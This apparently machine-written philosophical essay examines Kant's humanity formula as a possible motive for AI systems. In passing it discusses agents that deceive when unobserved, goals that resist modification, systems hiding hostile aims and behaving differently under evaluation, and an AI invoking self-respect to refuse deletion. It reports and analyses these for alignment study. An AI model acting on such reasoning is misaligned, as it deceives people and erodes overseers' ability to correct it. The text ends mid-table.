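# Valuing Humanity as an End: Kant's Principle as a Target for the Motives of Machines

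## Kant's principle and the idea of a moral motive for machines

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a German philosopher, held that every person has a worth that forbids others to treat them as a mere tool. He expressed this in a principle that philosophers call the humanity formula. It comes from *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book in which he looked for the most basic principle of morality. Kant tells each agent to use humanity, in their own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By "humanity" he means the rational nature that makes someone a person, though scholars dispute which part of that nature he had in mind.

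The same book also states the moral law as the universal law formula, which permits an action only if the agent could will that everyone act on its principle. Kant took this and the humanity formula to be formulas of a single law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, the most straightforward reading of that claim is that they generate exactly the same duties. Most philosophers who find Kant's ethics attractive do so because of the humanity formula.

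Some researchers want to use Kant's principle to guide artificial agents. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) turns it into a procedure that a program can use to determine whether an action is permissible. A more ambitious idea is to make regard for persons one of a machine's motives. Kant's vocabulary helps explain what that would involve, and one of his examples introduces nearly all of it.

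### The false promise

A man in distress needs to borrow money. He knows he will never be able to repay it, and that nobody will lend him anything unless he firmly promises to repay by a set date. He considers making the promise anyway.

Kant judges the plan by its maxim, the principle on which the man would be acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a maxim has three parts: a kind of act, the kind of circumstance in which the agent means to perform it, and the end the act is meant to achieve. Here the act is promising to repay, the circumstance is needing money while knowing he will never repay it, and the end is getting the money. That knowledge distinguishes him from an honest borrower, who could say the same words to the same lender while mistakenly expecting to repay. So nobody can identify a maxim from an agent's words or actions alone.

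A means is something that serves a purpose, and the honest borrower uses the lender as a means just as the liar does. Kant doesn't object to that, since people rely on one another's work all the time. He prohibits using people "merely" as means. The lie does this because the lender, in the words of Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's older translation, *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him". The lender has agreed to a loan but is really making a gift, and the plan works only as long as he doesn't know it. An honest borrower could explain the whole arrangement and still get the lender's agreement.

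"End" is the harder word, because in ordinary speech an end is a result someone wants to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts this with an end such as self-preservation, which people mostly respect by avoiding certain things, such as picking fights with mobsters. Humanity is first of all an end of this negative kind, which Kant describes as something "never to be acted against". The lender already exists, so the borrower can respect the lender's humanity by not lying, without having to produce anything.

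Kant also distinguishes things with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things with dignity, which cannot. The loan has a price, because any other thousand dollars would do as well and interest makes up for the wait. Kant reserves dignity for morality and for humanity so far as it is capable of morality, and he counts keeping promises among the things that have this inner worth. If the lender has dignity, the borrower cannot excuse the lie by showing that the money will do more good in his hands, or by secretly sending the lender something more valuable next year. This is awkward for anyone who designs machines to maximise a score, because a score is a means of trading one thing against another.

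The false promise breaks a strict duty, one that allows no exception for the agent's convenience. Kant also recognises wide duties, including a duty to help other people with their own ends. His reason is that treating people as ends includes making their purposes one's own, as far as possible. A lender who turns this borrower down today may do nothing wrong, but one whose policy is never to help anybody in trouble fails in this duty, because a wide duty requires action "sometimes and to some extent", in the Stanford Encyclopedia's phrase. Neglect of a wide duty therefore shows only over a long run of conduct, while a single lie is enough to breach the strict one. Kant holds that people also have both kinds of duty to themselves, a strict duty not to escape suffering by suicide and a wide duty to develop their talents.

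### Valuing people and finding them useful

Kant saw that the man might decide to be honest for either of two quite different reasons. He might be truthful from duty. Or he might reckon that the lie could come out, that losing people's trust would harm him more than his present embarrassment, and that it is prudent to make a habit of promising only what he intends to do. This habit would make him very hard to tell from an honest man, since he would no longer calculate case by case. But it would still rest on worry about consequences, and Kant remarks that deserting such a maxim "can sometimes be very advantageous to me".

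Writers on artificial intelligence make a related distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, an extremely capable agent might have no final goal except to calculate the decimals of pi. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whereas Kant thought that reason could do more than this.

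Suppose two software agents borrow from the same lender, each on behalf of a small firm. One counts respect for the lender as a person among its final goals. The other has only one final goal, to increase the firm's bank balance, and treats the lender as a source of credit. A false promise would bring in 1,000 dollars, future loans are worth 5,000 to the firm, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the lender will find out and refuse further business. The lie gains 1,000 and costs 4,500 on average, so the second agent, like the first, promises only what it will repay. Then the firm decides to close down, and future loans are worth only 500. The lie still gains 1,000 but now costs 450 on average, so the second agent lies. The first does not, although no one could have distinguished the two by their past dealings with the lender.

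The second agent stays honest only while the chance of discovery, multiplied by the value of the lender's goodwill, exceeds what it would gain by lying. It will behave differently from the first agent when nobody is likely to notice, when the person has nothing left to offer, or when a single betrayal would gain it a great deal. In an extreme version described by Bostrom, an agent that wants only decimals of pi might promote human welfare for as long as this was the best way to get them. Its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species.

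Instrumental concern still has value. Much commerce depends on it and works well because people are roughly equal in power and expect to meet again. Bostrom worries about agents for which those conditions no longer hold.

Final goals also tend to last. An agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it keeps wanting it, so it has a reason to resist changes to its final goals. By contrast, it will drop instrumental goals whenever it learns something new. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If his goal changed, he might join the other side, which is bad by the standard of his current goal. Dung concludes that a superintelligent system would usually keep a harmful final goal, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. A good final goal should be just as durable, but unfortunately one that is nearly right should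 be too. Bostrom allows exceptions, including one about promises. An agent that loses deals because nobody trusts it might decide, out of prudence, to make honouring its commitments a final goal rather than just a means, and let others verify that it has done so.

The first borrowing agent has what this report calls "pro-moral motivation", a standing final motive that favours doing what morality requires. "Standing" means that the motive is present in every situation, including those in which nobody has mentioned morality. "Final" means that it does not merely serve some further aim, which excludes the agent that cares only about the bank balance, however well it behaves. "Favours" means that the motive has some weight but can be outweighed. Kant asked for more, since he thought that an action has moral worth only when the agent does the right thing because it is right. The definition also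 leaves open what morality requires, and valuing humanity is one proposal.

The proposal does not fit Bostrom's framework perfectly. His examples of final goals are mostly outcomes or running totals, and an agent could treat respect for persons as another total. It would then try to minimise the number of lies, and might deceive one lender to prevent two deceptions elsewhere. An agent that valued the lender as an end in Kant's negative sense would not deceive the lender, even for that purpose.

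### Models, fine-tuning and alignment

The systems people now have most in mind are large language models. Such a model consists of a vast set of numbers, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. Further training shapes how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Nobody writes its aims in code, which is one reason they are hard to identify.

Fine-tuning is additional training of an existing model on selected examples to change its behaviour. Organisations routinely fine-tune models for their own line of work, and the effects can spread well beyond the examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after 40 steps of training on insecure computer code. When training stopped at step 8, the models performed the coding task and kept their alignment. If one round of training gave a model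 a regard for persons, another could presumably remove it without anybody intending it.

Alignment is a relation, so the word alone doesn't specify which feature of a system should match what. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds three answers in the research literature. Some researchers want a model's observable behaviour to fit what its developers intend. Others ask whether systems meet some outside social or moral standard in actual use. A third group worries about very capable future systems and wants to ensure that their aims do not lead them to take control from humans. Progress on one ideal can set back another. For example, reducing a model's factual errors helps its users, but also makes it more capable of working against humans if its aims are bad.

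Suppose the man in distress asks a chatbot for a warm, convincing message that promises repayment by Friday, and mentions that he will never pay. A model that only carries out its user's tasks writes it well. A model that values humanity also has to consider the lender, who is not in the conversation and whom nobody asked it to serve. Valuing humanity is an ideal about what a system aims at, like the concern with takeover, but its standard comes from morality rather than from the wishes of users or developers.

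Some Kantians will be uneasy about trying to give machines a moral motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against supposing, at least for the foreseeable future, that AI systems can be morally good or bad, and warns that people may shift their own responsibilities onto machines. These concerns are fair, but a developer can try to give a system a certain motive without calling the system virtuous, and the developer remains answerable for what the system does.

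### What a usable target must settle

The instruction "Make the machine value humanity" is too vague for anyone to carry out yet. It does not specify whether the machine should value the capacity to set goals, the capacity for morality, or something else that the lender has and the loan lacks. It also leaves open what valuing this requires. It seems clear enough that the chatbot should refuse to write the false promise, but much less clear whether it should also help the man look for an honest way out, or warn the lender.

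If reason alone leads agents to value humanity, a sufficiently rational machine might come to do so without help, but otherwise somebody has to supply the motive. D'Alessandro describes the familiar worry that artificial agents need not share human ideas about which ends are good or which means are permissible, and quotes Bostrom's view that "it will be necessary to master motivation selection". The humanity formula is an attractive choice partly because it addresses both parts of this worry by naming an end and limiting the means. Developers would still have to instil the motive, whether by programming the principle as an explicit rule or by training a model on examples and written principles.

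Finally, the developers need some way to tell whether the motive is there. Kant was pessimistic about this even for human beings. He wrote that however hard we examine ourselves, "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives", because moral worth depends on inner principles that nobody sees. Developers, unlike Kant, can put the same model through the borrower's case thousands of times, varying the chance of discovery and the value of the lender's goodwill, since the second borrowing agent's honesty depended on both. But this works only if the model treats the staged cases as real. Jha and colleagues describe the argument that a future system with unfriendly aims would have an incentive to hide them until humans could no longer interfere. Part of the ability needed for such concealment already exists. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*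 (2026), the release for an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Such a model may behave as if it is being observed even in a test where nobody seems to be watching.

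## What "humanity" means and who has it

Kant used "humanity" to mean rational nature, which need not belong to a human being. According to Dean's *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, Kant attributed it to God and thought that rational beings might well live on other planets. A patient in a permanent vegetative state, by contrast, is biologically human but lacks even minimal rationality. But "rational nature" is only a little clearer than "humanity", because Kant describes reason as having several parts.

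The two parts that matter most here are *Willkür*, the power to choose which ends to pursue, and *Wille*, the part of practical reason that presents moral principles to the agent as binding. The man who considers making a false promise has both. He can choose to get the money by lying, and his own reason tells him that he must not. A perfectly rational agent would always choose as *Wille* requires, but people often fail to.

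### Three readings

Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood, two leading interpreters of Kant, take humanity to be the capacity to set ends. They rely on a remark in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant's later book on particular duties, that the power to set an end of any kind is what distinguishes humanity from animality. This reading requires less of a being than the others do, though some versions add the ability to arrange one's ends into a consistent whole.

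The same book contains the main evidence against them. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, cites a passage in which Kant says that understanding and the ability to set ends give a human being only an outer value based on usefulness, which is a price. Someone who is good at forming and carrying out plans is worth more to an employer, but that skill does not give him dignity.

Other philosophers therefore take humanity to be the capacity for morality. Kumar (2021), in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, lists Henry Allison, Jens Timmermann and Barbara Herman among them. Allison describes it as the capacity to recognise and obey the moral law, which a person keeps even while disobeying. This fits the *Groundwork*, where Kant gives dignity to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. It also allows for a possibility Kant raised in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793),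 that a being might have reason but never be able to be moved to act by reason alone. Such a being could set goals and work out how to reach them, yet never do anything simply because it was right. Korsgaard and Wood would have to count it as an end in itself, whereas Allison would not. Sceptics now suspect that AI agents are close to this being, which for Kant was hypothetical.

Richard Dean defends a more demanding view, that humanity is a good will, meaning an actual commitment to morality. Someone can have this commitment and still sometimes give in to temptation. Dean admits that his view is unconventional, though Fasoro (2019) endorses it in *Humanity as a Duty to Oneself*.

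### Dean and Glasgow

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that nothing except a good will is good without qualification. He also says that humanity alone is an end in itself. These claims are hard to reconcile. In *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, Dean argues that "humanity" and "a good will" refer to the same thing. An end in itself has value for every agent, whatever that agent wants. Since only differences in what people want could make its value vary, it must be valuable in all circumstances. Anything valuable in all circumstances is good without qualification, and only a good will is good in that way, so humanity must be a good will.

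Joshua Glasgow, whose 2007 article Dean is answering, thinks Kant had two kinds of value in mind. Goodness belongs to things that we want to preserve, promote or bring about. Humanity has moral status, which others have to acknowledge whether or not the person who has it is good. A thief, for example, has a right to a fair trial. Glasgow's best evidence is a passage in which Kant calls the end in itself a self-sufficient end, as opposed to one that somebody has to produce. On Glasgow's view, anyone with both *Wille* and *Willkür* is an end in itself, whether or not they have a good will.

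Dean replies that Kant never states this distinction, as Glasgow concedes. Kant uses the same German word, *Wert*, for the worth of a good will and the worth of humanity, and he says that both have dignity. He also describes humanity as an ideal that each person should strive towards, which would make little sense if everyone already had it. Dean observes that the German *fähig* in "capable of morality", like the English "capable", often refers to an ability that someone has shown rather than one they could develop, as in "a capable surgeon". Finally, he argues that if the bare capacity already had the highest worth, nobody would have a reason to develop it.

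This last argument is weak. A child's capacity to learn can give the child a claim to schooling, which is a reason to develop the capacity. We can also reconcile Kant's two claims without accepting Dean's conclusion. In *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory*, a review of Dean's book of the same name, Frierson suggests that the capacity for choice always deserves respect, even though people can use it for evil. We may refuse to give a murderer a gun, but we may not torture him into abandoning his plan. If a will is wholly good, its particular choices deserve respect as well.

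The murderer is an awkward case for Dean because Kant says that we must respect even a vicious man, while adding that the man's deeds make him unworthy of respect. Dean takes this to mean that the vicious are not ends in themselves, but that we have good reasons to treat them as if they were. Contempt discourages wrongdoers from improving and weakens respect for people in general. Most importantly, nobody can reliably judge another person's character. Frierson doubts that these reasons are enough. He thinks Kant believed that people can sometimes tell that someone is evil, and if only good wills deserve respect, we ought to do our best to identify them. The hope of improving a bad man also doesn't rule out deceiving or coercing him, since that might improve him faster. Denis, in *Humanity, Obligation, and the Good Will* (2010), objects more directly that humanity cannot be a good will if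 a bad man has humanity in his person.

Dean's reply may work for neighbours and juries, but it is a poor safeguard in a machine, because it protects wicked people mainly when others don't know their characters. A system that had read ten years of a man's private messages might have much better evidence of his character, and would then have less reason to give him the benefit of the doubt.

### Humanity as a status

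Bader, like Glasgow, denies that humanity is a kind of goodness. On his account, to have dignity is to belong to the domain of universalisation, the set of beings across whom a maxim must hold. These beings are the "everyone" in Kant's universal law formula. Without them, the requirement to universalise would apply to nothing, just as the laws of motion would apply to nothing if there were no matter. A borrower who plans to deceive a lender has to ask whether the lender could act on the same maxim towards him, but he has no such question to ask about a log he plans to burn.

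This explains why bad people count. Morality on this account is reciprocal, so if the murderer's wickedness removed him from the domain, others would owe him nothing, but he would also have no duty not to kill them. Duties to oneself would be paradoxical too, because anyone who violated one would acquire a bad will, leave the domain, and turn out never to have had the duty. Membership must therefore depend on something an agent has before choosing, which rules out a good will, since a will becomes good or bad only through choice. Bader concludes that membership depends on the capacity to act morally, which includes being able to do what is right because it is right.

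His account also explains why a machine that respected the lender would not deceive him even to prevent two deceptions elsewhere. A status gives an agent nothing to add up, whereas values normally allow trade-offs. Bader quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that a Kant who thought in terms of such trade-offs would have told us to minimise the use of people merely as means.

The moral law governs an action only if both parties belong to its domain. A bear that kills a hiker does not infringe the hiker's dignity, because the bear is not subject to the moral law. A machine without the capacity for morality would be in the same position. Its developers could still build it to spare people, but the machine itself would wrong nobody if it failed to do so.

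Scholars still disagree about what Kant meant. Kumar finds that no existing interpretation fits everything Kant wrote about dignity, and proposes that dignity comes from the moral law and human nature together. Dean grants that Kant is not always consistent. Anyone who wants to build the principle into a machine will have to choose a reading, and it helps to know whom each one protects.

### Five cases

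An infant cannot yet set ends or grasp a moral principle, so all three readings exclude it if we apply them strictly. Defenders of these readings can reply that a capacity belongs to a person over a whole life, and that the infant has it in an undeveloped form. Dean cannot easily give this reply, because he argued that "capable" refers to an ability already shown.

A woman with advanced dementia may still decide that she wants to go into the garden. That might be enough to count as setting an end, but it hardly shows that she can arrange her ends into a consistent whole, and she has probably lost the ability to act on a moral principle. If capacities are judged over a whole life, she still counts as having humanity because of what she could once do.

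The unrepentant murderer can set ends, and can do what is right even though he refuses to. A dog meets none of the criteria for humanity. Kant classed animals as things "with which one can do as one likes", and objected to cruelty to them only because it weakens a disposition that is useful in our dealings with other people.

A capable artificial agent picks among possible actions and revises its plans when they fail. It sets at least subordinate goals, but a user usually supplies the main one, and Korsgaard or Wood might reasonably ask whether the agent has chosen anything. Whether it could act from a moral principle is a separate question, and it would have a good will only if it were actually committed to doing so.

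| Case | Capacity to set ends | Capacity for morality | Good will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Person with advanced dementia | Perhaps, for simple ends | Probably lost | Probably lost |
| Unrepentant murderer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dog | No | No | No |
| Capable artificial agent | Arguably | Disputed | Disputed |

Bader's domain has the same members as the middle column, since he also relies on the capacity for morality.

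Suppose that developers tell a machine to recruit subjects for drug trials and to value humanity, with no further instructions. The candidates are the murderer, the woman with dementia and the dog, none of whom has consented. If the machine takes humanity to be the capacity to set ends, it will spare the murderer and perhaps the woman. If it takes humanity to be the capacity for morality, it will spare the murderer and may well enrol the woman. If it takes humanity to be a good will, it could enrol all three, unless its instructions also include Dean's reasons for respecting people who lack one. A language model, having learned the word from ordinary writing, would probably take "humanity" to mean human beings and spare both the murderer and the woman. Kant scholars would call this reading mistaken, though it is fairly safe.

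Developers could also list the beings to be protected without settling what makes them ends in themselves. Dean separates these two questions when he recommends treating nearly all humans as ends, whether or not they deserve it. But a list works only for cases its authors have thought about, and they may not agree about the dog and the artificial agent.

### Korsgaard on animals

Korsgaard has come to think that Kant was wrong about animals by his own standards. She had argued that rational agents commit themselves to valuing humanity when they treat their ends as worth pursuing. In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023), Kahn distinguishes two ways Korsgaard extends this argument to other animals.

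In the weaker version, people have some of the interests they treat as important, such as avoiding pain, because they can feel. Consistency requires them to give the same interests weight in a hen or a sow. The stronger version concerns the self that has these interests. Things can be naturally good or bad for me because I am an animal, so when I treat my natural good as worth pursuing, I confer value on my animal self. I must then regard every animal as an end in itself. This would also include the infant and the woman with dementia without appealing to what they will become or once were, because things can go well or badly for them now.

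Critics object that I might value my animal nature only because it is the animal nature of a rational being. If so, I could consistently care about my own pain and ignore a sow's. Korsgaard answers that anyone who claimed this would be lying or self-deceived. She asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our reason and can decide whether somebody will torture us afterwards. She thinks nobody could sincerely say that the torture did not matter. She adds that nothing in her argument suggests such a restriction, and that it is more natural to suppose we value ourselves as animals.

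Kahn disagrees, arguing that some people could sincerely hold the restricted view. When he teaches Bernard Williams's thought experiment in which someone will wipe your brain clean and then torture you, few of his students think they should be afraid. He also points out that people care what happens to their own corpses without regarding corpses as ends in themselves. An informal classroom poll about memory loss is weak evidence about losing one's reason. But Korsgaard's argument works by showing people that they are inconsistent, so Kahn needs only some people who could hold the restricted view sincerely. Persuading those people to protect the sow would take a different argument.

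A developer who wants a machine to protect animals would therefore do better to say so outright than to expect the machine to infer it from the value of humanity.

### Artificial persons

If rational capacities are what matter, an artificial system might one day have them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that such a system could be a person even if it felt nothing. They start from John Rawls's view that, in questions of political justice, a person is anyone with two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, meaning the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. Someone who lacked it would not recognise other people's claims. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good, without which someone would have no ends to advance by cooperating.

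They argue that neither power requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding and applying principles are cognitive tasks. Rawls uses "acting from principles" mainly to rule out citizens who comply only while it suits them, so a non-sentient system could qualify if it stayed committed even when breaking the rules would be advantageous. The two borrowing agents differ in roughly this way.

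In July 2026, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar did not think any existing system was a person, whether a language model alone or one given memory and tools by current software. Personhood requires stable commitments over a long period, and it is not clear that anything could be a person for only a few minutes. They do not expect the two powers to appear simply because models improve, but they think developers may soon be able to design systems that have them. Such systems would have valid claims of their own, though not necessarily the same rights as humans, because they would need different things to continue existing and would have different reasons to cooperate.

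Most writers on the moral standing of AI focus on sentience instead. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, for example, argue that we owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. Sceptics such as Anil Seth reply that consciousness depends on biology and that computation alone cannot produce it. The case for requiring sentience is that if a system feels nothing, it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for it, and talk of its "own good" seems confused.

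Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer with the example of an artist who lives for her work and does not care whether she is happy. Her conception of a good life does not include feelings, so a conception of the good need not be about them. But the artist does have feelings, so the example does not show that a being without any could have a good. They also reply that Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite deep disagreements, so that conception cannot depend on a disputed theory of welfare. This is a reason to keep sentience out of a political definition, but it does not establish that a non-sentient system would be an end in itself in Kant's sense.

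Kant's own view gives some support to the idea that a being without feelings could be a person. He made autonomy the ground of dignity, and he counted God, who has no bodily pleasures or pains, among the rational beings. In human beings, though, the capacity for morality includes a feeling. Dean explains that beings with desires need respect for the moral law (*Achtung*) to counteract the desires that lead them away from it, whereas a perfect will might need only reason. A Kantian who wanted to require sentience would have to show that an artificial agent is like us in this respect and not like God. Korsgaard's later work seems harder to reconcile with unfeeling persons, because she now holds that things are good or bad only in relation to creatures that can feel.

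*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers when that is useful, and that both sides are looking for something that does not exist. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has done, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Nobody had to decide that the ship was conscious or that the river could reason. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers and outlived its owner might similarly need a legal identity so that a court could seize its funds, but that identity would not have to include the right to vote.

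This is a sensible way to think about liability, but it has a serious drawback as a guide to a machine's motives. If a person is whoever the community recognises as one, a machine that valued persons would stop protecting people its community no longer recognised. Leibo and colleagues allow that people can criticise one set of norms by appealing to another, but they deny that there is any standard outside all of them. Kant's formula is meant to protect the lender whether or not his community recognises him as a person.

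The formula also covers humanity in one's own person, so an agent that counted itself as having humanity would owe itself respect. Kant's duties to oneself forbid destroying oneself to satisfy a desire, as well as servility, which denies one's own dignity. Such an agent might object to doing whatever a user demanded, or to deleting itself for someone's convenience, and either objection could affect how safe the agent was. Dean points out that valuing rational nature does not mean producing as many rational beings as possible, so the agent would have no duty to copy itself.

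An agent could most easily conclude that it has humanity if humanity were the capacity to set ends, the least demanding definition. If humanity were a good will, the agent would have to judge its own commitment to morality, which Kant thought nobody could do with certainty. Developers who wanted the machine to respect people but make no claims for itself could tell it that it lacks humanity. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would agree that today's systems are not persons, but on their account a deliberate choice of architecture or training could change that, so developers would have to check whether the statement was still true for each new design.

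## What treating a person as an end requires

An agent can know who counts as an end in themselves without knowing how to treat them. Theunissen argues in *The Value of Humanity* that calling human beings ends in themselves is shorthand for saying that we must respect them, let them limit our choices, and work to further their ends. These requirements can seem to conflict when an agent could protect several people by wronging one. What it does then depends on whether it sees humanity as something to respect or something to promote.

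### Respecting a value and promoting it

Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, no matter who produces it. Respecting a value means keeping one's own conduct within the limits it sets. For example, a pacifist who refuses to fight respects peace, while someone who joins a war in the hope of ending all wars promotes it.

Suppose a gang has taken five hostages and will kill them all unless an agent kills a clerk who once testified against the gang. An agent that wants to minimise killings will kill the clerk, because one killing is fewer than five. It will do so even if there is only a one in four chance that the gang keeps its word, because killing the clerk then leads to an average of 4.75 killings (the clerk, plus three-quarters of five) rather than five.

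An agent that respects each person rules out killing the clerk before it considers how many people each option would save. It then does what it can for the hostages by permissible means, such as keeping the gang talking while the police approach. Numbers can matter when it chooses among permissible plans. If one would save three hostages and another would save all five, it has good reason to save five.

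The two agents also differ in how easily other people can control them. Anyone who can credibly threaten two murders can get the minimising agent to commit one. The agent that respects persons refuses under the same threat, although the hostages may be killed as a result.

Many philosophers find this refusal paradoxical. If killing is so terrible that the agent must not kill one person, how can it be right to let five be killed? The hostages have humanity just as the clerk does, and an agent that lets them die may seem to care more about its own innocence than about people. This problem is called the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

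The most common reply is that morality gives each agent its own task. This agent must not kill, and neither must the gang, but nobody is responsible for minimising the total number of killings. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* points out that this gives no guidance when all the killings would be the agent's own. Suppose the agent poisoned five people this morning and can make the antidote only by killing the clerk. If its task is to minimise its own killings, it should kill the clerk. The paper rejects that conclusion and makes the constraint relative to time as well as to the agent, so that what matters is whether the agent kills now. This is harder to apply to software, because one model can run as thousands of copies, and somebody would have to decide whether a killing by one copy also counts as another's.

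Portmore argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can accommodate these constraints by adopting a Kantian theory of value and ranking outcomes differently for different agents. This view, which Portmore calls "Kantsequentialism", might appeal to engineers because it lets them express a constraint as a ranking. But no finite weight yields an absolute prohibition. In a crude version, an agent that counted a killing it committed as 20 times as bad as one committed by anyone else would spare the clerk when five lives were at stake but kill him to save 21. Bader objects that such schemes locate the disvalue in the agent's own actions and not in humanity. They also give every agent a different ranking, whereas Kant wanted an end that all agents share.

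Bader rejects the paradox's assumption that killing is wrong because killings are bad events that should be minimised. On his view, the clerk's status requires the agent to spare the clerk, even if killing the clerk would save other people. The philosopher Frances Kamm has added that if the agent were permitted to kill the clerk, it would be permissible to kill any of the six people when doing so would save more lives. The hostages would live, but everyone would have a lower status. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the hostages could still reasonably prefer survival to inviolability.

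### Tests for using someone merely as a means

The agent that spares the clerk needs to know which acts to rule out. Kant offers little help beyond his remarks on the false promise. He says that the lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing and cannot "contain" the end of the action in himself. Philosophers have drawn several tests from these remarks. We can try them on the deceived lender, on a shop assistant who sells a customer a kettle, and on a case from Samuel Kerstein's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Treating Persons as Means*. In that case, a patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and badly injured. Only an experimental treatment might save her life, so the doctor gives it to her as part of a study of a new way to prevent blood loss.

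All three people serve someone else's purpose. Roughly, an agent uses a person when it does something to or with them and intends their presence or participation to help achieve its end. Under a good test, the borrower acts wrongly, but the customer and the doctor do not.

**Actual consent.** On the simplest test, an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person has not consented. The borrower fails this test because the lender agreed to a loan, not a gift. The customer passes because the shop assistant has agreed to serve customers. But the doctor trying to save the patient also fails, because the patient has agreed to nothing. Even trivial acts fail, such as standing where a stranger's body will keep the sun out of your eyes.

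The test is also too lax. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, imagines a genocidal dictator who forces members of an ethnic group into dangerous medical experiments. One victim agrees because he believes the results will benefit humanity, but the dictator would have used him anyway. It would be odd to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means.

Kleingeld therefore applies the test to the agent's reasoning. You avoid using people merely as means only if you make your use of them conditional on their genuine consent, and do so as a matter of moral principle. Kleingeld (2024) illustrates this in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* with two medical researchers. Immanuela does no wrong when she takes proper care to obtain consent but a subject's identical twin tricks her by signing in the subject's place. Maleficent uses her subjects merely as means because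 she goes ahead believing they have refused, even though they have consented. A false belief excuses an agent only if the agent is not to blame for it, so a man who ignores a woman's visible discomfort is not excused by thinking she was willing.

This version explains what was wrong with the dictator, but the unconscious patient is still a problem for it. Kleingeld discusses a similar case, in which a passer-by gives CPR to a jogger who has collapsed. She says the passer-by isn't using the jogger at all, because the end is to save the jogger's life and the means is CPR. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, finds this unconvincing, since Kleingeld herself holds that using someone's body counts as using the person, and the passer-by can't perform CPR without using the jogger's body. Even if Kleingeld is right about the jogger, her answer is harder to extend to the doctor, who also wants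 the patient's results for the study.

**Possible consent.** Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard ask whether the other person *could* consent. For O'Neill, consent is possible only if the person could stop or change what is happening by refusing. Deception removes that power because the lender doesn't know what to refuse, and coercion removes it because the mugger will take the wallet even if the victim refuses. A customer passes this test because the shop assistant can decline to serve them. The doctor fails this test too, since the patient can't refuse anything, and so does a police officer who arrests a suspect.

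The test still fails if we blame only agents who caused the other person's inability to consent. We would then no longer blame the doctor, but we also couldn't blame a man who sexually assaults somebody whom a stranger has drugged. We would still have to blame a husband who lies to his sister-in-law because she would give away his wife's surprise party. Kleingeld objects to Korsgaard's version in particular. Korsgaard asks whether the nature of an act makes consent impossible. Removing a healthy person's organs is not that kind of act, because an extreme altruist might agree to it. Korsgaard's test would therefore give us no grounds to blame a surgeon who took the organs of someone who had refused.

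**Sharing the end.** Kant also says that the lender cannot contain the borrower's end. On one reading, this is logically impossible because a lender who wanted the money never to come back would not be making a loan. But a passer-by could want his mugger to have 100 dollars, so this reading may not explain why the mugging is wrong. Korsgaard suggests instead that the borrower's lie prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to the borrower's end. By that standard, lost hikers would wrong a stranger if they secretly followed him down a mountain because they were too embarrassed to ask for help.

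The most promising version concerns practical rationality. A lender who wants to pay his rent cannot rationally also aim at never seeing his money again, and he wouldn't give up paying his rent for the borrower's sake, so he cannot share the borrower's immediate end. Only the immediate end counts, because if the borrower planned to spend the money on cancer research, the lender could share that aim and the promise would still be a lie. The shop assistant can share the customer's aim of getting a kettle. The patient presumably wants to live, so she can share the doctor's aim of stopping the bleeding, although she might not care about the study.

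Competition is a problem for this kind of test. According to Kerstein's *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), such a test implies that you wrong your opponent in a tennis tournament by trying to win. Two players who both want first place can't share that end, and neither will give it up. The same might be true of a customer who insists on the cheapest kettle when the assistant badly wants to sell the most expensive one.

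Kerstein combines the last two tests. Roughly, an agent uses another person merely as a means if the agent can reasonably believe that the other can neither consent to the use nor share the immediate end. The tennis player can avoid the match by withdrawing, and the sister-in-law can share the aim of surprising the guest of honour, so neither is wronged. The patient cannot consent but can share the end. If she carried a card refusing experimental treatment, the doctor would no longer have reason to believe she could share it, and treating her would be wrong. Kerstein makes an exception when the person being used is also using somebody. The victim of two muggers may push one into the other to escape, although the mugger neither agrees to this nor shares the aim.

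| Test | Deceived lender | Shop assistant | Unconscious patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Wronged | Not wronged | Wronged |
| Possible consent | Wronged | Not wronged | Wronged |
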